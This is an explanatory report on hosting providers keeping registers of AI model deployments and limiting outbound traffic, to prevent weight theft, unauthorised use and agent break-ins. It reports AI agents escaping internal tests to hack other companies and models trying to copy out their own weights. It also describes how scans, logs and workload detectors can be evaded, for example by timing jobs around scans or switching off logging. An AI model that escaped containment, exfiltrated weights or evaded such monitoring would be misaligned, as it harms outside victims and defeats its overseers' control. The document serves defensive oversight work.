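# Tracking where AI models run and controlling their outbound connections: duties for hosting providers

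## Which duties are meant, and whom they would bind

A hosting provider, or host, operates the computers on which AI models run. Some hosts are cloud companies that rent machines to anyone with an account, and others are teams inside an AI developer that run machines for their colleagues. A law, contract or standard could place two duties on hosts. The first is to keep a continuously updated record, called the register of deployments, of which model runs in which environment. An environment is a group of physical or virtual machines with its own boundary to the rest of the network. The second duty is to restrict what those environments can connect to. Both duties are meant to prevent model theft, unauthorized use of models, and break-ins by AI agents into other people's systems.

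A thief targeting an AI model would want its weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines these as the mathematical parameters that allow a model to process inputs and generate outputs. They are stored as a large file of numbers. A trillion parameters at one byte each fill about a terabyte. To run the model, a computer loads the file into the memory of its AI chips and applies a comparatively small amount of ordinary code to it, so anyone who copies the file and has suitable chips can run the model too. According to *CloakLM* (2026), a paper on protecting weights in chip memory, training a leading model takes months of engineering and millions of dollars of computing, but a competitor with a stolen copy could offer the model at negligible marginal cost.

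Network controls can do a lot to stop the theft of a terabyte file of model weights, but other AI secrets are harder to protect. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) contrasts weights with the techniques and design know-how behind them, which are spread across source code, documents and people's memories, and some of which a person can pass on in a brief conversation. Network controls can do very little to prevent that. They also cannot keep the weights of open-weight models secret, because the developers have already published them for anyone to download and cannot recall them. Restricting the connections of an agent built on an open-weight model is still useful, though, because the agent can attack outside systems.

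A deployment is one running copy of a model in a particular environment, or a group of copies that someone manages together. A public chatbot is a deployment, and so is a copy that three researchers use for a test. One model can have many deployments. According to *CloakLM*, training tends to happen on uniform, purpose-built clusters, while answering requests is spread over rented chips, shared data centres and distant sites, each of which needs the weights. A deployment is also narrower than a product. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) distinguishes the model from the AI system around it, which adds components such as user interfaces and content filters. It defines an agent as a system that can act autonomously.

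A network connection is inbound or outbound depending on which side starts it. A user's question reaches the model over an inbound connection, and the answer returns over the same one. When an agent downloads a software package or opens a web page, its own environment starts the connection, so the connection is outbound. The usual way to restrict outbound connections is default deny, in which the host blocks all destinations except those on an allowlist. But data can leave over either kind of connection. Someone who has taken over a machine could send out the model's weights as the "answer" to an inbound request. An allowlist would not stop that, but a limit on the total amount of data leaving the environment would stop it or at least slow it down.

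### Four hosting arrangements

How much a host can see, and what it can shut down, depends mostly on who installs the model. Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) give the fullest account of this in *Governing Through the Cloud*, a study of the roles that providers of computing power could play in AI regulation. They count in-house teams as providers too, so that a developer cannot escape a rule by labelling its usage "internal".

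A developer that runs its models in its own data centre can have full technical access to them. It can read the code, the weights and the traffic, and it can shut down a single process or a whole building. That access does not automatically give it a single list of everything that is running. In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped an internal test and broke into another company's systems. OpenAI's technical report on the incident describes new company-wide tools, still in development, to identify and halt evaluation workloads by workload type, agent type or task. (A workload is a program or group of programs running on a host's computers.) Presumably responders had no equally quick way to do this before. The other weakness is that nobody outside the firm is watching. Heim and colleagues point out that the developer and the provider are then essentially one entity and may have an incentive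 to collude, and they suggest direct inspections or whistleblower schemes to compensate.

A customer that rents cloud machines installs its own software on them, typically inside virtual machines that the cloud provider creates on its hardware. The provider knows who pays, which chips the customer has and for how long, how much power they draw and how much data moves between them. Some providers also record how busy each chip is. By design, providers do not normally inspect the customer's code and data, including model weights. Heim and colleagues think a provider can probably use the outward signs to tell a large training run from a model that is answering requests at scale, but it cannot tell which model it is. Providers routinely close accounts, but in the same researchers' 2024 assessment, they could not shut down one particular model wherever it runs without looking at customers' code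 or data. Providers and customers share responsibility for outbound traffic. The provider operates firewalls for its network and offers tools with which customers manage the traffic of their own machines, so whether a given machine has a sensible allowlist depends largely on the customer.

With a managed service, the host loads the model itself, and customers only send requests and receive answers. The host can identify the model and version on every machine because its own software installed them. It can also withdraw a model from one customer, or from all of them, and leave the rest running. Heim and colleagues exclude services that offer ready-made models from their definition of a compute provider, but these deployments are easy to record in a register. Deployments are harder to record when customers upload their own weights, because the host may not know which model the file contains.

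The operator sees least when it rents out bare machines or only space. On a bare machine, the customer is responsible for all the software, and the operator has difficulty collecting measurements from inside the chips, though it still controls the network. A tenant that rents only space brings its own machines, and the operator supplies the building, power, cooling and often the internet connection. The operator can then observe only electricity use and traffic volume, and can intervene only by switching off a rack or a cable. Since the tenant runs the computers, it would most naturally keep the register, and a rule could reasonably require the operator only to control the outbound connection.

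These arrangements can also be combined. A developer may rent cloud machines and run a managed service on them, which makes it both a customer of the cloud company and a host for its own customers. The two firms then see different parts of the same deployment, so any duty to keep a register has to specify which of them records it.

### Three harms

Theft of model weights is the harm with the longest list of methods. Irregular's *Securing AI Model Weights* lists 38 attack vectors and a range of attackers from opportunistic criminals to well-resourced states. It summarizes a report that the security firm's chief executive co-wrote with RAND. A model could also steal its own weights. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard for defending AI developers against the most capable states, treats models that may try to copy themselves out as a distinct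 form of insider threat.

Limiting outbound traffic is attractive here because it does not require guessing an attacker's method. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) gives the simplest form of the argument, which is that if only 10 GB leaves a data centre, an attacker cannot have stolen more than 10 GB of data. Anthropic applied a version of this when it released Claude Opus 4, by limiting the rate of outbound traffic from the environments that hold model weights. Because the weights are a large file, they would be slow to copy out under such a limit, and unusual bandwidth use can trigger a block. The register lists the places that need these limits.

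These duties leave two gaps. A network limit does not stop someone from carrying a drive out of the building. And a competitor can copy much of what a model does without obtaining the weights, by collecting its answers in bulk and training another model on them, which is called distillation. eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026) covers a warning by three US agencies that six China-based firms had distilled Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models. Neither duty does much to prevent this, because the answers leave as ordinary replies to what look like ordinary customers.

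A second kind of harm falls on outsiders, when an AI agent inside one environment breaks into systems elsewhere. *Security incident disclosure* (2026), from Hugging Face, the model-sharing platform that OpenAI's models entered in July, describes an intrusion that an autonomous agent system carried out from start to finish. *AISN #78* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reported that models from both OpenAI and Anthropic had escaped internal testing and hacked companies. The duty to restrict connections addresses this harm most directly, since an agent with no route to a system cannot attack it. That includes indirect routes through permitted services that themselves have wider access. Once something has gone wrong, the host needs the register to match the network addresses and times a victim saw to a deployment, so that it can stop the right one.

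People may also use a model without permission, and in that case the weights may never move. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos*, relays a Bloomberg report of such a case. Anthropic had limited Mythos to about 40 companies because of the model's hacking abilities, but members of a private chat group gained access on the day of the public announcement. One member was an Anthropic contractor, and the group guessed the model's location from leaked information about the company's past practices. Anthropic said it was investigating a report of access through an outside vendor's environment.

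Outbound rules are of little help in a case like that, because the intruders came in from outside and wanted only answers. The register is the relevant duty, but it helps only indirectly. An entry that records which deployment exists, in whose environment and for which users gives the host something to compare actual log-ins with, though securing access is a separate matter. The register would do more against a different version of the same harm, in which someone starts a copy that should not exist, say from stolen weights on rented machines. The host could then look for a running model with no entry. But a cloud company that cannot tell which model a customer runs will not notice one, so this benefit is large in a managed service and may be close to nil on a bare machine.

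### Why each duty needs the other

A firewall is a device or program that allows or blocks network traffic, largely based on addresses. It can enforce a rule that machines in a certain address range may contact only one package server. But ordinary network traffic doesn't reliably identify the model behind it, so a rule such as "this model may reach only these destinations" is enforceable only once somebody has turned it into a rule about an environment. To do that, they need to know where the model runs, which the register records.

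A host without this knowledge can still apply one rule to every environment, but the strictest rule would stop work that needs the internet, and the loosest would leave dangerous workloads uncontained. Even before the July incident, OpenAI set different rules for different workloads. It intended some research workloads to run with no internet or tools, and gave others limited access to a browser or to software packages. Its new architecture uses technical controls to block high-risk or untrusted workloads from direct or indirect internet access, apart from a cached service that specific workflows need. Rules like these work only if someone has already sorted the workloads by risk and knows where each one is.

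The same goes for controls around the weights themselves. Thiergart and colleagues put every system that needs direct access to the most sensitive weights, for training or for answering requests, into "Weight Enclaves", with a physical limit on how much data can cross the boundary. AI models run their experiments elsewhere, in confined environments. The limit does not protect a forgotten copy of the weights outside the enclave.

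A register also depends on outbound controls, because it is accurate only as long as models stay where it lists them. If an environment can send a terabyte to any address, an unregistered copy of a model may be running somewhere else by the next day. Outbound controls make such a transfer harder, and their logs can expose it.

A host can, however, cut off a whole building without knowing anything about the models inside, and Thiergart and colleagues want their wider network to have no external connections. Such blunt rules may be the only ones available to an operator of bare machines. But few commercial hosts could sell machines on those terms, and a host that makes exceptions needs to know what it is making them for.

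The burdens and benefits fall on different people. Developers want to keep their weights from leaving, but they also want researchers and agents to be able to fetch things from the internet, and these aims conflict. Hosts would do most of the work and take much of the blame when a control fails. Customers rent machines partly on the understanding that the operator will not look inside, and a register somewhat weakens that understanding. Regulators need records that they can check, especially where the developer and host are the same firm. Third parties on the internet have no contract with any of the others and usually cannot tell whose model is attacking them.

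## The register of deployments and how it is kept accurate

A new register lists what people say they will run. It soon becomes inaccurate because researchers start tests by hand, software moves models between machines, and people forget to close entries when a project ends. To keep the register accurate, the host has to make it hard to start an unlisted model and regularly compare the register with what is actually running.

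### From launch to closure

Before launch, whoever wants to run a model fills in an entry in the register, and someone responsible for the environment where it will run approves the entry. Software can approve routine cases, such as another copy of a chatbot that is already running, under rules a person set earlier.

The launch then has to pass an automatic check. Large clusters use an orchestrator, a program that assigns workloads to machines. Kubernetes, a widely used orchestrator, lets the operator install an "admission controller", which inspects each request to run a workload and can reject it before the workload starts. The controller would look up the model's entry in the register, compare the fingerprint of the weights file with the registered one, and refuse the launch if there was no entry or the fingerprints did not match. It could also apply the entry's network rules, so that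 the model never runs without them.

Anyone with administrator rights on a machine, including an AI agent that has obtained them, can bypass this check by starting a program directly, without going through the orchestrator. An approved program can also download a different model after it has started. So the host needs to scan as well. One scan queries every orchestrator and machine for running programs, and looks especially for those that fill a lot of AI-chip memory, as a large model does. Another scan searches storage for weights that no deployment is using, because a thief can copy those too. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI includes a commitment to keep a registry of where weights are stored.

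Software compares the results with the register, entry by entry. A running model without an entry is an obvious risk. An entry without a running model is also a risk, because its firewall openings and passwords may still work and another program could use them. Each mismatch needs a named person to resolve it, a deadline, and a default action if the deadline passes. Cutting off the model's network access is a sensible default for internal tests because it preserves the work and the evidence. For a public service with paying customers, a host would probably want a person to confirm the mismatch first.

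When a deployment ends, the host stops its programs, revokes its network permissions and passwords, and either deletes its copies of the weights or records where they remain. The host should keep the closed entry in the register, because a victim may not report an attack until weeks later.

The US Department of Defense's guide to applying its existing security controls to AI (DoD, 2025) covers monitoring and decommissioning as separate stages of a system's life. According to the guide, AI systems may also change while in operation, for example when someone updates the training data or adds a model. A register entry can therefore become wrong even if nobody has started or stopped a deployment, so any change to the model, hardware or permissions should trigger an update.

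A host that introduces a register also has to record the deployments already running, because the admission check only catches new launches. Some of these deployments may have been running for months. DoD does not apply its guide retroactively, but it wants organizations to use it in their annual reviews and, where feasible, when they upgrade a system. That schedule would be too slow for a register. A host could instead do a one-off count of everything running, or set a date by which every deployment has to restart and go through the check.

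### What an entry contains

The table shows the necessary fields, with an invented deployment of an invented model called Larch.

| Field | Invented example | Main use |
|---|---|---|
| Model identity | Larch-2, compressed version, with the fingerprint of its weights file | Finding every copy of a model |
| Ancestry | Compressed from Larch-2, which a team fine-tuned from Larch-1 | Finding relatives of a flawed or stolen model |
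| Owner | A named engineer and a deputy | Reaching someone who can explain or stop it |
| Location | Data centre 3, cluster B, with network addresses | Applying firewall rules and tracing complaints |
| Hardware | 16 AI chips, with serial numbers | Checking against the host's stock of chips |
| Purpose | Internal test of coding ability | Judging whether the permissions make sense |
| Permitted users | Six members of the testing team | Comparing with actual log-ins |
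| Permitted connections | One internal package server | Writing the allowlist |
| Status and dates | Running since 3 March, review due 3 April | Finding entries that someone should close |

Software should fill in as many of these fields as possible, because people make typing errors and copy old entries. It can measure the location, hardware and start time, but a person has to state the purpose, and a scan cannot confirm it. A deployment registered as a "coding test" could be doing something else on the same chips, so a host shouldn't grant risky permissions based on the stated purpose alone.

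A popular chatbot may run as thousands of copies that start and stop all day, and a separate entry for each would make the register unreadable. One entry can cover all copies that share the same weights, environment and permissions, if it includes an up-to-date count of them. If the host gives some of those copies internet access, they need their own entry.

Each deployment should also have its own account on the host's systems. NIST (2026), the US standards agency, suggests in a January outline of AI security guidance that organizations consider giving each training pipeline, model service and monitoring agent a unique identity. If five deployments share an account, the logs may show that one of them contacted a victim's server but not which one.

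The register would be useful to a thief because it lists where the weights are and what each environment can connect to. The people who gained access to Anthropic's Mythos model had to guess where it was, but a leaked register would have given them its location. Hosts should therefore limit who can read the register, log every change, and keep AI agents from editing their own entries.

### What counts as the same model

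The simplest way to identify a weights file is by its hash, a short value that a standard algorithm computes from the file's contents. Identical files always have the same hash. Changing a single bit produces a completely different one, so a hash reliably identifies exact copies but can't detect near copies.

Near copies of a model are common, and they have different hashes from the original but would still be useful to a thief. Converting a file to another format or splitting it into pieces changes the hash even though every number in the model stays the same. Quantization compresses a model by storing each number less precisely. Going from one byte per parameter to half a byte shrinks a terabyte of weights to 500 GB, and the result often behaves much like the original. Fine-tuning, or further training on a smaller set of examples, changes the numbers and therefore the hash.

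A model's behaviour can also change while the hash of its main file stays the same. Developers often fine-tune a model by leaving its original weights unchanged and training a small add-on, called an adapter. Low-rank adaptation is a typical method. For a table of 8,192 by 8,192 weights, which holds about 67 million numbers, an adapter of rank 16 adds two tables of 8,192 by 16. These hold about 262,000 numbers in total, or 0.4% of the original. A scan for very large files would miss the adapter. The register therefore has to list the adapter's hash as well as the main file's.

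The host needs a record of descent to connect related weights files. For each new file, the record lists its hash, the parent file or files it was made from, the operation that produced it, the data used in any training, and who ran the operation. A file can have several parents because developers sometimes merge models by averaging their weights.

Suppose testers find a hidden backdoor in Larch-1. If the host searches only for the model's hash, it will find only exact copies. The host can use the record of descent to find Larch-2 and the compressed version in the table as well, and then test whether the backdoor survived in them.

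Restrictions should pass from a parent model to its child unless someone decides otherwise. *SAFE-AI* (Kressel, Perrella and colleagues, 2025), a security framework from the US nonprofit MITRE, similarly argues that if a model changes after exposure to sensitive information, its operator has to assume the model now contains that information and protect the model accordingly. A fine-tuned child can therefore need stricter rules than its parent. Distillation needs a separate label because a model trained on another model's answers inherits some of that model's abilities but none of its weights.

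Whether two models count as the same depends on the host's purpose. A host trying to prevent theft should treat a compressed copy as the original. When reconstructing an incident, however, it should not treat two models as the same just because their weights are identical, since a model's instructions, tools and settings also affect what it does. NIST warns that minor configuration changes could significantly alter a model's behaviour. The register therefore needs to include the model's exact hash, its family, and its configuration at the time.

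The software that trains and converts models should write the record of descent automatically. If someone converts a file by hand, the new file has no record, but a storage scan can still find an unexplained file of several hundred gigabytes. For a model acquired elsewhere, the record may have to start with the download. According to Kressel and colleagues, most organizations will run language models of this kind and will have little or no way to determine their risks. A host can at least record the source, date and hash, and mark the earlier ancestry as unknown. Someone could also enter a false parent, which is one reason to use digital signatures and hardware attestation.

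### Sorting the mismatches

Suppose a host has 500 registered deployments and its hourly scan finds 520. (The numbers in this example are invented.) The host can't work out from the totals alone how many deployments are unregistered, because some registered ones may have stopped. If 10 had stopped, 30 of the 520 would be unregistered. The software therefore has to check each deployment it finds against the register. Suppose it finds all 500 registered deployments, which leaves 20 unregistered.

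| Cause | Extras | Response |
|---|---|---|
| The scan counted a deployment twice while it moved between machines | 8 | Correct the scan |
| The owner had approval, but the entry reached the register late | 5 | Complete the entry and fix the delay |
| The owner closed the entry, but the program kept running | 3 | Stop the program and withdraw its permissions |
| A researcher started a test by hand | 3 | Register or stop the test, and close the way around the check |
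| Nobody recognizes the deployment, which is a compressed copy of a restricted model | 1 | Disconnect it and investigate a possible theft |

Without the eight duplicates there are 512 real deployments, of which the register correctly lists 500, or 97.7%. The other 12 include the possible theft. A host that reports only the percentage could show an excellent record in the same week that its best model is stolen, so it should also report how long the unexplained cases stayed open and which models they involved.

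The eight duplicates are only scan errors, but they also matter. Eight false alarms an hour would add up to 192 a day, and staff would soon stop reading them carefully. Fixing the scan may improve security more than scanning more often.

The percentage also depends on where the scan looks, because a deployment it cannot see is missing from both the 500 and the 512. A scan can miss whole classes of workload. *Agents could have slipped past the OpenAI monitoring system* (Constantin, 2026) reports that when the safety nonprofits METR and Redwood Research began testing OpenAI's system for monitoring its internal AI agents in July 2026, the system did not cover reinforcement learning runs, in which a model learns from scores on its own attempts. That system reviews what agents do and is not a register, but a register can have the same kind of gap. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring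 Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) describes the system as it stood up to 21 July and does not assess changes already under way. *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that the company now monitors every reinforcement learning run and evaluation of models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra. To apply such a threshold, OpenAI has to know which model each run involves.

A host can find gaps in its scans by comparing the number of AI chips in its purchase records with the number its scans account for. If it owns 10,000 chips and the scans account for 9,400, the other 600 may be idle, broken, or running something that no scan covers, and someone should find out which.

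The host can also test its scans by starting harmless unregistered deployments in randomly chosen places. If the scans find 36 out of 40, the estimated detection rate is 90%, although with so few tests the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 77% to 96%. This test measures how well the scans find ordinary deployments, and those that someone is trying to hide will be harder to find.

### How often to scan

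An hourly scan misses most short jobs. An instantaneous scan at the start of every hour detects a ten-minute job only if the job starts in the last ten minutes before the hour. If the job starts at a random time, the chance of this is 10/60, or about 17%. In general, the chance of detection is the length of the job divided by the time between scans, up to a maximum of 100%.

Ten minutes is long enough for a program to send out the whole compressed model described above. Over a connection of 10 gigabits per second, it could send 750 GB in that time, which is more than the model's size.

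If the same job runs repeatedly at unrelated times, scans are more likely to catch it at least once. For ten runs of a ten-minute job, the chance that hourly scans see at least one is 1 − (5/6)^10, or about 84%. But that assumes nobody is trying to avoid the scans. Someone who knows the schedule can start each job just after a scan and never be seen. Scanning at random times, on average once an hour, prevents this. Each run then has about a 15% chance of being caught, slightly below the 17% for hourly scans, but an attacker can't lower it by choosing when to start the job.

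The host could scan every ten minutes, which would catch every ten-minute job but only 20% of two-minute jobs. This would take six times as many scans as hourly scanning. To catch every job that matters, the host would have to scan at intervals no longer than the shortest of them, which may last only a few seconds.

Event-driven logging closes this gap with fewer resources. The orchestrator and the operating system on each machine write a record whenever a program starts or stops, instead of checking at intervals. A job leaves two records whether it runs for ten minutes or ten seconds, so in principle no job is missed because it was short. The software can compare these records with the register immediately or the next morning.

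The log can be incomplete because a machine may lose records when it crashes, or an intruder with administrator rights may switch the logging off. The host can immediately send each record to a separate system that the workload cannot alter, and number the records so that a missing one leaves a visible gap. Each machine can also send a regular signal to show that its logging still works. Scans remain a useful check on the log. If a scan finds a running model with no start record in the log, either the logging failed or someone bypassed it.

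### The standards behind the register

Hosts can take most of this from NIST's catalogue of security controls, Special Publication 800-53, which US federal agencies generally follow and other organizations use voluntarily. Its control CM-8 requires an inventory of system components that is accurate and complete, has no duplicates, and is detailed enough for tracking. One addition to CM-8 requires updates whenever someone installs or removes a component. Another requires automated detection of unauthorized components, with a response such as isolating them or cutting their network access. Both additions are in NIST's "moderate" baseline, the set of controls for systems where a security failure would have serious but not catastrophic effects.

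CM-8 is weak for this purpose because the organization itself decides how detailed the inventory is. A host could comply by listing every server and software package without listing any models. A law that relied on CM-8 would have to add that model weights and deployments count as components.

Control CA-7, on continuous monitoring, requires an organization to decide what it will measure, how often, who receives the results and how it will respond. NIST Special Publication 800-137, from 2011, explains how to build such a programme. NIST uses "continuous" to mean often enough to support decisions about risk, not necessarily without interruption. An hourly scan could therefore qualify, but a host that relied on it would have to explain why it was acceptable to miss five out of six jobs that last ten minutes.

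NIST has begun to adapt the catalogue to AI through overlays, which are selections of controls with added guidance for a particular use. So far it has an outline for predictive AI, such as systems that forecast machine failures or score job applicants. In the outline, NIST assumes that organizations already apply the moderate baseline, and links to release 5.2.0 of the catalogue. NIST extends the baseline configuration, the approved set-up from which an organization tracks changes, to AI software, data pipelines and model configuration files. It applies this guidance to training and maintenance but not to deployment. It also proposes vulnerability scans at deployment, after significant changes to a model or pipeline, and at regular intervals. A register needs the same combination of event-driven and scheduled checks.

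The outline's list of further candidate controls includes CA-7 (continuous monitoring) and SR-4 (provenance) but not CM-8 (system component inventory). The omission may not be significant, since the moderate baseline already contains CM-8 and NIST describes the list as incomplete. Still, the outline currently has no AI-specific guidance on inventories.

Later volumes on generative AI, AI agents and AI developers should be more relevant to hosts. NIST planned to publish the first drafts by the third quarter of fiscal year 2026 (April to June) and finish the series in 2027. In October 2026, NIST renamed the project's web page *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, after an executive order required agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence". The most recent document on the page is still the January outline. The outline lists model weights as a system component,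 which supports including them in a CM-8 inventory.

In the meantime, hosts can borrow from *SAFE-AI*. The paper, by Kressel and colleagues, divides a system into its environment, AI platform, model and data, and considers how each control applies to each part. An inventory built this way would list the machines, software, weights and training data separately, so that a host with a complete list of machines could still see that its list of models was missing.

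Standard file formats already exist for the fields on identity and ancestry. They were designed for bills of materials, which are machine-readable lists of the parts in a product. Software companies use these lists to find which of their products contain a faulty component. CycloneDX, a format from the security foundation OWASP, has covered machine-learning models since version 1.5 in 2023 and has fields for a component's ancestors, descendants and variants. SPDX, a Linux Foundation format, added profiles for AI models and datasets in version 3.0 in 2024, and can record that one item descends from another or that a model was trained on a particular dataset.

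A model's bill of materials stays with it wherever it runs, so one bill can serve 50 deployments, each with its own register entry. The hash of the weights links the bill to each entry. A host could require a valid bill before a model passes the admission check, and a new bill naming the parent model whenever someone fine-tunes or compresses a model. But the supplier writes the bill, which can be incomplete or false, and checking the format alone will not reveal that a parent model has been left out.

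## What a host can learn about a customer's workload, and what it may look at

A customer who rents machines can leave a model out of the register, and the host then has to work out what is running from outward signs. The host may want to know whether the workload is training a model or using one to answer requests (inference), and which model it is. Most of the research is about telling training from inference, but a host looking for stolen weights needs to identify the model. A thief doesn't need to train a finished model, and inference on a stolen model looks much like inference on a legitimate one.

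The table lists the signals a host can use, starting with the least intrusive.

| Signal | Does it separate training from inference? | Does it identify the model? |
|---|---|---|
| Bills and type of chip | Only roughly, through scale | No |
| Chip activity over time | Yes, in tests on machines with up to eight chips | No |
| Power draw | Yes, in tests on one chip and in simulations | No |
| Traffic between machines | Probably, for large training runs | No |
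| Traffic to users | Often, because a training run has no users | Sometimes, from a short list of known models |
| Files and memory | Yes, if the host can read them | Yes, if the host can read them |

### Bills, chip activity and power

Heim and colleagues consider billing records very difficult or impossible for customers to falsify. The records put an upper limit on how much computing a workload can do. Suppose a customer rents 1,000 chips for 30 days, and each chip can perform 10^15 operations per second. The chips could perform at most about 2.6 × 10^24 operations in that time. That is about a fortieth of 10^26, the threshold above which a US executive order, rescinded in January 2025, required developers to report a training run. The host can therefore use the billing records alone to rule out a training run of that size.

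A host can learn much less about inference from a customer's bills. A model with a terabyte of weights fits on one machine with eight Nvidia B200 chips, which hold 192 GB each, or 1,536 GB in total. Many customers rent such machines for ordinary purposes, so a thief who only wants to use a stolen model would not stand out.

Nvidia's chips also measure how busy they are, how much memory they are using, how hot they get, and how much data goes in and out. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) used nine such readings, taken once a second, to detect training. The method relies on training taking more computation than inference, about three times as much per token (a word or part of a word). In inference, a model processes each token in a forward pass. Training adds a backward pass, which works out how to adjust the weights and takes about twice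 as much computation as the forward pass.

Rahman and Tajdari recorded 1,404 runs on nine models of Nvidia chip, covering training, inference and other work such as graphics rendering and cryptocurrency mining. They used the recordings to build a classifier, a program that sorts workloads into categories. It was right 98.2% of the time, identifying 98.9% of training and mislabeling 3.06% of everything else as training. When they tested the classifier on a chip model left out of its training data, it was more than 99% accurate on undisguised workloads.

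They then tried to fool the classifier with 20 families of disguise, designed over five rounds, and retrained it after each round. It caught every disguise of a kind already in its training data. Detection fell to between 43% and 87% against the hardest new disguises, which came from an attacker who could study the classifier's inner workings. The classifier caught at least 99.6% of disguises that spread the training workload across several chips.

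These results assume that the readings are genuine. A customer on a bare-metal server controls all the software and could send the host false readings. Rahman and Tajdari think the method needs tamper-resistant hardware to work against such a customer.

A power meter outside the customer's control avoids this problem. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a probe around the power cables of a single Nvidia H200 chip and took ten million readings a second. They recorded 930 five-second traces of 17 open-weight models and 25 non-AI workloads. Their classifier separated training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, even on models it had not been trained on. The weight update was the most recognizable part of training.

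Gargiulo and Kulp also tried four disguises, which slowed training by 28% to 69%. They tested each one on a detector trained on only the other three. It caught three of the disguises at least 99% of the time, but the fourth only 48% to 88% of the time. Adding a rule for spotting the weight update raised detection to at least 98%. They tested only one chip, and other hardware may behave differently.

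A host is unlikely to put such a probe on every chip, but it may already meter a rack or a whole building. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) describes a method for that kind of meter. In a large training run, all the chips compute together and then exchange results, so the building's power use rises and falls about once a second. This rhythm drifts as parts overheat or slow down, and the method tracks the drift. It detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs from five minutes of readings, with a false-alarm rate of 1%.

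The best disguise in the study hid training in up to 73% of five-minute windows. Over a whole day, however, the detection method caught at least 87% of the disguised runs, with a false-alarm rate of 0.1% per run. In small-scale tests, training an equally good model with the disguise took 93% to 267% more computing.

All of the power traces came from a simulation in which one workload accounted for 90% of the peak power. Traces from a cloud building with hundreds of customers would be much harder to interpret, unless the host metered each customer's racks separately. Any other load with a similar rhythm would also trigger the alarm. Measurements from real data centres do support the basic difference between training and inference. *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (2026) cites a study of cloud data centres in which training left only about 3% of the power capacity spare,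 because the chips peak together, while inference left about 21%.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that training and inference may become more alike, and so harder to tell apart. Reinforcement learning already mixes the two, because the model generates many answers during training.

### Network traffic

Machines that train a model together usually have to exchange gradients, the adjustments to the weights that each machine has calculated from its share of the data. For a model with 70 billion parameters, at two bytes per gradient, each copy of the model has 140 GB to share at every step, whereas a thousand-word answer is only a few kilobytes. The host can measure the volume and timing of this traffic at its network switches without reading it, even if it is encrypted. A large model that answers requests may also run across several machines and exchange a lot of data,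 but that traffic varies with users' demand instead of following the regular cycle of training steps.

There is less evidence that network traffic reveals a customer's workload than there is for power or chip activity. Rahman and Tajdari found that exchanges between chips made training easier to detect, but they tested only single machines with up to eight chips, not a network of machines. The volume of traffic might also reveal roughly how many parameters a model has, though many models have similar numbers.

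A host can learn more about which model is running from the traffic to users. Chatbots usually send an answer in pieces as they generate it, and models differ in the size of the pieces and the pauses between them. Encryption hides the words but not this pattern. In *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks*, Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues (2026) sent each of 60 prompts 100 times to each of ten open-weight models, producing 60,000 encrypted exchanges. Their classifier identified the model with 97.7% accuracy, against 10% for random guessing. With 20 models, accuracy was still 92%.

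Rewording the prompts reduced accuracy from 93.2% to 69.5%. Changing the temperature, a setting that controls how random the answers are, reduced it to between 75% and 88.8%.

A host would face harder conditions than these. The classifier could choose only among models in its training data, so it would mistake an unfamiliar model for one of them. To find a stolen model that its developer had never released, the host would need sample traffic from the developer. The original ten models were also small, with about 3 to 15 billion parameters, and ran on the same server. The pattern depends on the whole serving system, not only on the base model. The classifier could tell apart two models built on Qwen3-14B, one of which had been trained further in scientific reasoning, so if a thief fine-tuned a stolen model, its traffic might no longer match the developer's sample.

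If the customer's service is open to the public, the host can also send it questions and study the answers, as any user could. Pouryousef and colleagues describe an earlier tool, LLMmap, that identifies models this way. *Fingerprinting Inference Systems of Large Language Models* (2026) presents a method that identifies the serving software and the type of chip from prompts and answers alone. Neither method works on a private deployment that the host cannot query.

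### Files and memory

A host that can read a customer's storage can compute the hash of each large file and compare it with the hashes of stolen models. An exact match is close to conclusive, and the host learns nothing else about files that don't match. To find compressed or fine-tuned copies, it would have to compare the weights themselves. It could also scan the memory of a running machine, where the weights may be readable even if the stored file is encrypted. This is the most intrusive option because the same memory holds the customer's code and its users' prompts.

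Customers can prevent a host from reading their data, both in storage and during processing. Lu (2025) notes in *Compute Monitoring* (Harvard Journal of Law & Technology) that Amazon and Microsoft let customers keep their own encryption keys, so the host can't read the stored files. Amazon, Microsoft and Google also offer confidential computing, which uses hardware to hide data from the host while the machine is processing it. The host can still see how much encrypted data a customer stores, but a terabyte could as easily be video or backups as a frontier model.

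### Why most alerts would be false

Suppose a cloud host runs 10,000 workloads, of which 20 are undeclared deployments of frontier models, the most capable models of the day. Its detector catches 95% of these deployments and raises a false alarm on 2% of the other workloads. These numbers are invented, and nobody has published a detector that does this. The host would catch 19 of the 20 deployments and wrongly flag about 200 of the other 9,980 workloads. Only 19 of the roughly 219 alerts, or 8.7%, would be correct.

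A false-alarm rate of 2% is not unusually high. A detector with the same error rates as Rahman and Tajdari's training classifier would find nearly all 20 deployments but raise about 305 false alarms, so only 6% of its alerts would be correct.

Checking more often produces more false alarms. A day has 288 five-minute windows, so a detector with a 1% false-alarm rate per window would raise about three false alarms a day for every innocent workload. Kimpson and colleagues get a much lower rate by combining a whole day's windows before deciding whether to flag a workload. If a detector of frontier deployments matched their 87% detection rate and 0.1% false-alarm rate, the host would get about 17 correct alerts and 10 false ones.

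The host can also check only the workloads that use a large number of chips. If there are 200 of these, and they include all 20 undeclared deployments, the original detector would raise about four false alarms, and 84% of its alerts would be right. But this filter would miss a thief who runs a stolen model on one eight-chip machine.

An alert that is right 9% of the time is a good enough reason to ask the customer a question, but a poor reason to search its files or shut down its machines.

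### Searches and disclosure under US law

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution protects people from unreasonable searches by the government, but it doesn't restrict a private host that looks at customers' data for its own reasons. Lu argues that this could change if a law requires the host to look, because courts may then treat the host as an agent of the government.

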